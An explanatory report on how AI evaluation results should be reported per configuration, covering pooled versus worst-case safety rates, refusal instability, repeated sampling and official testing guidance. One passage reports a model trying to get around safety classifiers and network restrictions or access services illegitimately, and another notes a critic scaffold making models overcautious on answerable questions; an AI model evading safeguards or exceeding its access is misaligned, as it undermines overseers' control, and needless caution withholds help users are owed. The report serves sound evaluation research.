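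The BBQ loss combines two opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the accompanying passage clearly answers, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the correct answer is "unknown". In a follow-up experiment, strongly worded instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers on the clear questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold may therefore have made the models too cautious rather than more prejudiced.

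Even the large map-reduce loss is an average of different changes, including a 19-point fall on TruthfulQA and an 8-point rise on the refusal benchmark. Pooling also hides how much scaffolds can matter. Gringras found that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the benchmark, but DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

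### The reliability of a single safety score

Gringras also asked whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds could serve as a general safety score. The method, generalizability theory, estimates how well the differences between models would hold up if the tester had picked other benchmarks and scaffolds. It divides the variance in the models' average scores into a stable part and a part that depends on the choice of tests:

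G = stable variance / (stable variance + test-dependent variance).

The estimate was 0.251, on a scale where 1 means that the choice of tests makes no difference and 0 means that the averages contain no stable information about the models. Gringras estimates the stable variance at about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points between models. The formula then implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points from the choice of tests. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

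However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the true reliability could be anything from useless to very good. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, whose sycophancy answers had come from an older Gemini model by mistake. Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini.

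Gringras concludes only that these data do not justify using a combined safety score to decide whether to release a model. It would be wrong to cite 0.251 as proof that such scores are unreliable.

### Effects of format and scoring

Some of the measured changes may not be changes in safety. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original prompts contained answer options, but the options rarely reached the calls that answered the sub-questions, with at most five prompts at any one position including them. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, and none of it for Llama 4. Part of the map-reduce loss therefore seems to come from missing answer options, though anyone who ran these tests through that scaffold would still get the worse answers.

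The question format had large effects without any splitting. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Sycophancy resistance was 19.6 points higher with open-ended questions, and the bias score was 4.8 points better. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. A program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

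Scoring rules also affected other results. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keyword. That method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, compared with a language-model judge. Answers that the scoring program could not read counted as unsafe, which lowered Opus 4.6's scores in particular. Its map-reduce loss on multiple-choice questions is 14.7 points with those answers included and 10.7 without them.

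Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models being tested. Removing Opus from the analysis shrinks the pooled map-reduce loss to 5.6 points and makes the small losses under the other two scaffolds statistically insignificant. The scaffolds were also simple, and the benchmarks do not cover dangerous capabilities or deception. Developers have since released much newer models, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current products.

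### Has a pool passed when every configuration failed?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows pooled verdicts that are wrong for particular models, but not a pool that passes while every configuration fails. Under the multi-agent scaffold, the pooled verdict of no meaningful change on the multiple-choice questions fits three of the six models reasonably well, because their scores moved by a point or less.

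The result for sycophancy under map-reduce comes closest to this pattern. Four of the five models moved by more than 2 points, and Mistral Large 2 moved by 1.2. All five measured changes exceed the stricter 1-point margin that Gringras lists as an alternative, while the pooled change of +0.4 is within it. But Mistral's change amounts to six questions out of 500, and the pooled estimate is too imprecise to pass the formal test even at 2 points. Three of the five changes are also improvements, so they aren't safety failures.

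Properly documenting a case would require limits set before the test and a separate result for each configuration. *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports separate results, but Wintermute and colleagues chose not to set limits because they think the right level of caution depends on who has access to the model.

Once someone sets limits for passing, real scores can also produce a pooled pass when every configuration fails. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often four small open-weight models refused harmful requests, and counted the requests on which each model's verdict changed between runs.

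| Model | Responses that refused | Requests with a changing verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 82.9% | 24.9% |

Suppose a company required a refusal rate of at least 82% and verdicts that change on at most 25% of requests. The average meets both requirements, but Gemma fails the first, Qwen 3 fails the second, and the other two models fail both. These limits are invented and fitted to the scores, so the example shows only that measured results can follow the same pattern as the five-configuration table.

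### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen's study, first posted in December 2025, is mainly about whether one test run is enough to show that a model refuses a request. Each model received 876 harmful requests under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so a new seed usually gives a different answer. A language-model judge labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels under different settings.

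Verdicts were generally less stable at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds was 5.1% at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.3, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1.0. For Gemma 3, it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%.

Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, so a tester who looked only at the average would have picked the least stable setting as the safest. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers looked safe only because they were too muddled to help the person asking.

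Some of the instability comes from the judge. Of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's verdict changed at temperature 0, at least 9 changed only because the judge was inconsistent, and a second judge raised Llama's total from 27.3% to 32%. Instability also depends heavily on the subject of the request. In one analysis, 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label), while none of 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability was therefore in a category where what counts as harm is debatable.

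Like a union score, the share of requests with a changing verdict can only grow as a tester adds runs. The range of 18% to 28% therefore depends on Larsen's use of 20 settings, and 100 settings would probably produce a higher range. A more direct measure of the risk of testing once is how often a single response matches the verdict from repeated sampling, which for Llama was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

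### Failures that appear only with repeated sampling

A model that fails on one response in 100 will usually pass a short test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from machine stress-testing and treats failure as a probability per use. In a first experiment with 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature, 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

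Failures therefore rose with temperature, whereas compliance in Larsen's study was lowest at the highest temperature. The studies used different prompts and definitions of failure, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a tester can't assume that an average measured at one temperature is a conservative estimate for another.

Broadwater reports that four models looked similar with three or fewer responses per prompt and differed substantially with more, and concludes that shallow tests greatly underestimate the risk. That conclusion cannot be right for the overall failure rate. If a model fails on 5% of responses, the expected rate is 5% whether the tester collects three responses per prompt or 100. A small sample makes the estimate noisier, but not lower on average. It does miss many of the prompts that can cause a failure.

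A later study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), separates the two quantities. It ran 5,694 prompts on two small models, with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

| Measure | 5 responses per prompt | 150 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompts with a failure | 771 | 1,554 |
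| Gemma 3n E4B, unsafe responses | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, prompts with a failure | 84 | 290 |

The rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, while the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The count of prompts grows with repetition for the same reason pass@k does. If a prompt causes a failure on 1% of responses, five responses will all be safe 95% of the time, and 150 will all be safe 22% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even 150 responses will all be safe 86% of the time, so the larger counts are probably incomplete too.

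They may also include false alarms, because grading errors inflate such counts just as they inflate a union score. One of the researchers checked 200 responses and agreed with the automated judge on only 80% of them.

The hidden failures were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the first five responses and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Looking for prompts similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well.

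### One failing configuration in use

Averaging suits safety results poorly. If a company deploys five configurations and one of them often gives harmful answers, the good behaviour of the other four does not protect the people who use that one. Coding results are different when the company tests five configurations and deploys only the best, because it can then ignore the other four.

People who want harmful answers can also choose where to ask, and determined ones are likely to ask wherever the protection is weaker. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports that the model handles harmful requests better with the safety instructions on its chat site than through the programming interface without them. An average of the two scores would overstate the protection on the programming interface.

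Testers have reason to pool results because serious failures are rare. Suppose five configurations each give a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and the tester sends 1,000 requests to each. The pool will contain about five failures, but any one configuration has a 37% chance of showing none. The pooled rate is a steadier estimate of the average failure rate, but the tester can't use it to find out whether one configuration is much worse than the others. In a test of this size, the separate rates may not be enough to show this either.

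### When the pooled rate measures total harm

A pooled rate is the right measure of how much harm a whole service causes. If configuration c handles N(c) requests and gives harmful answers at rate r(c), the expected number of harmful answers is the sum of N(c) × r(c) over all configurations. Dividing that number by the total number of requests gives the pooled rate. In the five-configuration example, a million harmful requests spread evenly over the configurations and categories would produce about 76,000 harmful answers. A regulator comparing total harm from one year to the next would need that figure.

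For this purpose, the weights have to match real use. Suppose one configuration handles 96% of requests with a harmful rate of 0.1%, and another handles 4% with a rate of 5%. The service's overall rate is 0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.296%. A plain average of the two rates gives 2.55%, which is more than eight times too high. Even the correct total doesn't show that the small configuration causes about two-thirds of the harm, which the company would need to know to reduce it. The total would also rise if people seeking harmful answers found the weak configuration and switched to it.

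Severity also needs separate treatment because a pooled rate counts a rude reply and dangerous medical advice as one harmful answer each. If the types of harm differ between configurations, the total number of harmful answers can fall while the damage increases.

Monitoring of real use often produces pooled rates. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored. This rate is a useful measure of how common the behaviour was overall, but it doesn't show whether the attempts were spread evenly or came mostly from one scaffold. A problem concentrated in one scaffold would need a different remedy.

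## How to test and report each configuration

A pooled rate can measure the total harm a service causes, but it can't show that each configuration is safe. Other claims require different statistics, which can be calculated from the same score table.

### Choosing a number that fits the claim

| Claim | Result to report |
|---|---|
| This product scores at least 70% | the score of the one configuration that customers run |
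| This product is safe | the worst result among the configurations in use |
| This model cannot do something dangerous | the best result that testers can draw out of it |
| This training method improves models | the average change over many configurations |

A product claim is about what a customer will get, so the tester chooses one deployable configuration, runs it unchanged on every task and reports its score. If a company sells a fast mode and a thorough mode, each needs its own row in the results table.

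A safety claim requires every configuration in use to meet every requirement. A tester can check each configuration separately or check the worst result on each requirement, and the verdict will be the same because the order of two "every" conditions doesn't matter. Order does matter for a claim that some configuration meets every requirement, because different configurations could meet different requirements without any one of them meeting them all.

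If attackers can switch between configurations, even the worst configuration's failure rate can underestimate the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Suppose two configurations each give harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, with no overlap between the two sets. An attacker who tries both configurations gets a harmful answer to 10% of the requests.

Requiring every configuration to pass also protects against lucky passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe configuration 5% of the time. If all ten configurations have to pass and one is unsafe, the company wrongly approves the product at most 5% of the time, because that configuration must pass its own test. If one pass out of ten were enough and all ten were unsafe, at least one would pass about 40% of the time.

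Checking each configuration separately produces more false alarms. Suppose ten configurations each truly mishandle 2% of requests and the limit is 2.5%. With 500 requests per configuration, at least one will have a measured rate above the limit in about 90% of tests. With 5,000 requests each, that falls to about 6%.

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous covers every way of running the model, so a single reproducible success refutes it. A failure supports the claim only for the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers used, so they need to report these with the result.

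Claims about training methods are different because they concern the effect of training rather than the quality of the resulting model. Suppose a model scores 60%, 66% and 70% with three prompts, and further training changes these scores to 66%, 67% and 69%. The average rises by two points while the best score falls by one. The training helped with most prompts, but a developer who has already found the third prompt is better off keeping the old model.

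### The case for averaging over prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued for averages of this kind in *State of What Art?* (2024), when most benchmarks used one fixed instruction per task. They had a language model reword the instructions, checked the results by hand and kept about 200 wordings for each of 25 tasks. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples per task with each wording. Scores differed significantly between wordings on 21 of the 25 tasks. On 15 tasks, they found two wordings that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

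Those models are very old, and scoring may explain part of the variation. On many of the tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, and Hua and colleagues later showed that crude scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording.

The paper also proposed three metrics. MaxP is the model's score with its best prompt, and AvgP is its average over all prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP to developers of a single application, who can build the best prompt into it, and AvgP to companies presenting a new model. For a platform with many uses, they combine the two:

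CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)).

Suppose model X scores 80% with its best prompt and 50% on average, while model Y scores 70% and 65%. The combined score is 56% for X and 66.5% for Y, so Y ranks higher despite its lower best score.

The combined score is not a success rate, and no user of Y should expect 66.5% of requests to succeed. But it always lies between the average and the maximum, because the formula can be rewritten as

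CPS = AvgP + (1 − MaxP)(MaxP − AvgP),

where the last term is never negative. On a single task, it therefore can't clear a bar that every prompt missed. It can clear one that the average missed, as Y does with a bar of 66%.

The choice of metric affected how the models compared. On LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, models from the LLaMA family matched models from the T5 family with the best instruction wordings but scored lower on average, because they did poorly with many of the other wordings.

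The winner's curse affects MaxP more than the other two metrics. If a prompt's true score is 50%, its measured score on 100 examples has a standard error of five points. The highest-scoring of 200 such prompts would therefore score nearly 14 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Using the same examples for every prompt reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new examples.

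### Estimating scores for a hundred prompts

Running many prompts on a large benchmark is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so a full table for one model and 100 prompts would need 1.4 million answers. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues estimate the 100 scores from a small part of the table. Their method, PromptEval, works like this:

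1. Choose a small set of prompt–question pairs, spread evenly over the prompts and questions, and run the model on those.
2. Give each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ. Choose values that make the observed results as likely as possible, if the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − θᵢ)).
3. Fill in the missing cells with the fitted chances.
4. Average each row to estimate that prompt's score.

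More elaborate versions predict a prompt's quality from its text. On MMLU, the method gives accurate estimates using about as much compute as running two prompts in full.

The result is a range of scores, and different users can look at different points in it. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user with no experience of writing prompts. Estimates near the middle of the range were usually accurate with 200 answers per subject, less than 1% of the full table, but estimates at the extremes needed more.

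Their MMLU results show that the need for averaging depends on how broad the claim is. Scores averaged over all 57 subjects differed fairly little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, scores from the best and worst prompts typically differed by about ten points. But a typical subject has only about 250 questions, so chance could account for much of that gap.

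PromptEval can't replace the full table for computing a union score, which depends on whether one prompt solves tasks that another misses. PromptEval can't show this because its formula assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty under every prompt. About five of the 100 prompts score below the 5% point, so that point isn't the worst case.

The grader's prompt can also affect the results. In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues gave an AI judge 100 differently worded instructions for scoring the answers of four similar models. The models' ranking changed with 36% of the wordings. A complete record of a test therefore includes the grader's configuration.

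### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

Scaffolds are harder to average over than prompts because someone has to build each one. The main data that Hardy and colleagues analysed included only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks. The same runs rank complete model-and-scaffold systems much more reliably than they rank the underlying models, because differences between scaffolds count as noise only in the model ranking.

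Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, as Gringras did for safety scores. It splits the variance in the results into parts:

- M: some models are better than others everywhere.
- S: some scaffolds are better than others for every model.
- F: some models fit particular scaffolds.
- P: some models do well on particular tasks.
- Q: some scaffolds do well on particular tasks.
- E: everything else, including luck.

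If every model attempts n tasks under each of k scaffolds, then

model reliability = M / (M + F/k + P/n + E/(nk)).

S is missing because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their order. For someone choosing a complete system, however, a good scaffold and a good fit are real advantages, so both count as signal:

system reliability = (M + S + F) / (M + S + F + (P + Q + E)/n).

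Suppose M, S, F, P and Q are all 1, and E is 3.3, roughly the value Hardy and colleagues assume in their model. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, system reliability is 0.98 and model reliability is 0.66. Adding unlimited tasks would remove P/n and E/(nk) but leave F/k, so model reliability could rise only to 0.67. Spreading almost the same number of runs over six scaffolds, with 33 tasks each, raises model reliability to 0.82.

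The same limit applies to the real benchmarks, where adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise model reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The intervals are wide because two or three scaffolds are too few to measure the effect of scaffolds precisely.

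Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can push every model past a threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks, which is a problem for safety rules that depend on a fixed score.

They also give a good reason for pooling. For claims about which models are better across varied agent tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

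Hardy and colleagues tested their pooled estimates against rankings on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 models. Pooling is useful here because the claim concerns the models in general, so the average doesn't have to match a configuration that someone could buy.

### Checking a published score

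A reader who can get the underlying results can check a headline score in five steps.

1. Write down the claim and the exact configuration it concerns, including the number of attempts per task.
2. Collect the result of every configuration on every task, including configurations that the announcement left out.
3. Compute the worst, mean and best scores of the configurations, and their union score.
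4. Compare the headline with these four numbers.
5. Run the chosen configuration again, unchanged, on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

Step 3 requires testing every configuration on the same tasks. If some configurations were tested on fewer tasks, readers can compare configurations only on the tasks they share. When there are several requirements, the table also needs a column showing whether each configuration meets all of them.

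Suppose the worst configuration scores 58%, the mean is 65%, the best is 71% and the union is 84%. A headline score of 84% is probably the union. A headline of 78% exceeds every configuration's score, so the tester may have combined results from different configurations, weighted tasks unequally or used a selector. A selector that a user could run is legitimate, but it needs its own row in the table. A headline above 84% must come from other tasks, another grader, or a configuration or attempt that is missing from the table.

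A headline of 71% matches the best single configuration, but the tester may have picked that configuration because of a lucky result. The rerun in step 5 deals with this if it includes enough new tasks. For example, the configuration's true score might be 73% and the bar 70%. If the test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a configuration whose true score is only 70%, the rerun needs roughly 600 new tasks to give the 73% configuration a 50% chance of passing, and roughly 1,400 to give it an 80% chance. Many agent benchmarks have 500 tasks or fewer, so they often can't confirm a narrow pass.

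### Bounds when the table is missing

Companies often publish a headline without the table behind it. Simple arithmetic can still limit what the missing results could be.

Suppose K configurations have a union score of U on T tasks. Each of the U × T solved tasks has at least one success in its column, so the table contains at least U × T successes. Sharing these among K rows gives an average of at least U/K per row, and the best row is at least as good as the average. Therefore

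U/K ≤ best single configuration ≤ U.

If the union score U is below the bar, all K configurations missed it. If U/K is at or above the bar, at least one configuration passed. Otherwise, the union score doesn't show whether any configuration passed. With two or more configurations, U/K is at most 50%, so a union score alone can't prove that any of them passed a bar above 50%.

The lower bound is tighter if the tester also reports V, the share of tasks that every configuration solved. At least one of the K configurations solved each of the remaining U − V tasks, so the best configuration scores at least V + (U − V)/K. In Hao and colleagues' comparison of five scaffolds, at least one scaffold solved 184 of 300 problems and all five solved 52. The best scaffold must therefore have solved at least 37 problems by the first bound and 79 by the second. It actually solved 147, well above both bounds.

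For safety results, if K equally weighted configurations have a pooled failure rate of p, the worst one fails at a rate of at most K × p. With five configurations and a pooled rate of 1%, none can have a failure rate above 5%, so the pooled rate alone shows that all five meet a 5% limit.

Another bound helps with two requirements. Suppose one configuration meets the first on a share a of the items and the second on a share b of the same items. At most 1 − a of the items fail the first and at most 1 − b fail the second, so

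a + b − 1 ≤ share that meets both ≤ the smaller of a and b.

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and follows the safety rules on 85% of them does both on at least 75% and at most 85%. The guaranteed minimum falls quickly as requirements are added. An agent that meets each of ten requirements on 95% of its tasks may meet all ten on as few as half of them. There is no guaranteed minimum if the rates come from different configurations or different tasks.

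Recording both outcomes for each item gives the exact share that meets both requirements. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) checked agents' results on 220 work tasks for completeness and for problems such as invented sources. Of 5,940 results, 2,348 (39.5%) were complete, but 113 of those had another problem, so 37.6% met both requirements. If the paper had reported only the 39.5% and, say, a problem-free rate of 90%, the share meeting both could have been anywhere from 29.5% to 39.5%.

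### Two benchmarks that keep configurations separate

SQBench also shows how to report configurations. Sun defines a configuration as a model plus the settings used to call it, and gives every configuration the same agent software, tools and limits on a given task. Sun fixed the 27 configurations before the analysis and ran each one once on every task, without picking the best of several answers or repairing any afterwards.

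Different effort levels of the same model get separate rows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.1% at high effort and 36.8% at maximum effort, and a single row for the model would have omitted one of these results or averaged them. With one run per task, some of the difference could be luck.

Sun fixed the weights in advance too. Composite tasks such as data analysis count for 60% of the main score, and basic skills and industry-specific work count for 20% each. Kimi K3 leads with 60.5%. Using whichever of the top three configurations did best on each kind of task would give 61.3%, a gain of less than a percentage point.

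*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) shows how the winners can change depending on whether agents are ranked by their typical or best results. Seven coding agents each tried to train a good model on seven machine-learning problems, with five runs per problem. The main table gives the mean and spread of the five runs, and an appendix gives the best runs.

| Agent | Problems won on average score | Problems won on best run |
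|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 1 |

Opus 4.7 also had the highest overall average, but it would not come first on any problem if the paper reported only the best runs. Kimi K2.6 had the best single run on the forecasting problem, but its average there was fifth of seven and slightly worse than the program the agents started from. The best runs might matter to someone who can make five attempts and recognise the best result, but someone who runs an agent once should look at the averages, as Kampa and colleagues do.

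Their scores may still include some selection luck. Four of the seven problems use validation data for the final score, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a model. An agent that tries many versions could therefore get a higher score by choosing a version on the same examples used to score it.

### Official guidance on the tested configuration

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). NIST describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The guide is meant for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents, whether they work for developers, customers or outside testers.

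Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each practice in the draft. The draft emphasises documenting the test settings, and recommends that testers qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. If testers published item results for every configuration, readers would have the whole score table. The draft also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which fits the difference between claims about safety and claims about dangerous capability.

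The Princeton researchers want the guide to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times. They also want reports to include the variation between runs and the severity of failures, since an average can hide a rare but disastrous mistake.

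A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, applies a family of statistical models similar to Hardy and colleagues' to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and splits the variance in those results into its sources.

The most specific advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that outside testers define the purpose of a test before designing it. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. If the aim is to predict how useful a product will be, the test should resemble real use as far as practical. Testers who adjust a prompt or setting between runs should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result.

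This record would show how many configurations a tester tried before choosing one. The guide also warns that attempts to draw out a model's abilities can miss abilities the model has or overfit to the test. However, it does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves to other documents the tests of agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave, where many of the hardest choices about configurations arise.

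The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold under real conditions, so a company that tests one configuration and releases another would need to show that the results also hold for the released one. Reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without a full description of the configuration.

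The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on who checks the safety of AI models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, so it is too early to say whether the standards will specify which configurations the companies must test.

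Two commentaries from the audit industry argue that the accord also needs rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the plan for independent assessments, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both authors work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable, because accepting one pooled safety rate is much less work for an auditor than asking for a separate result from every configuration in use.
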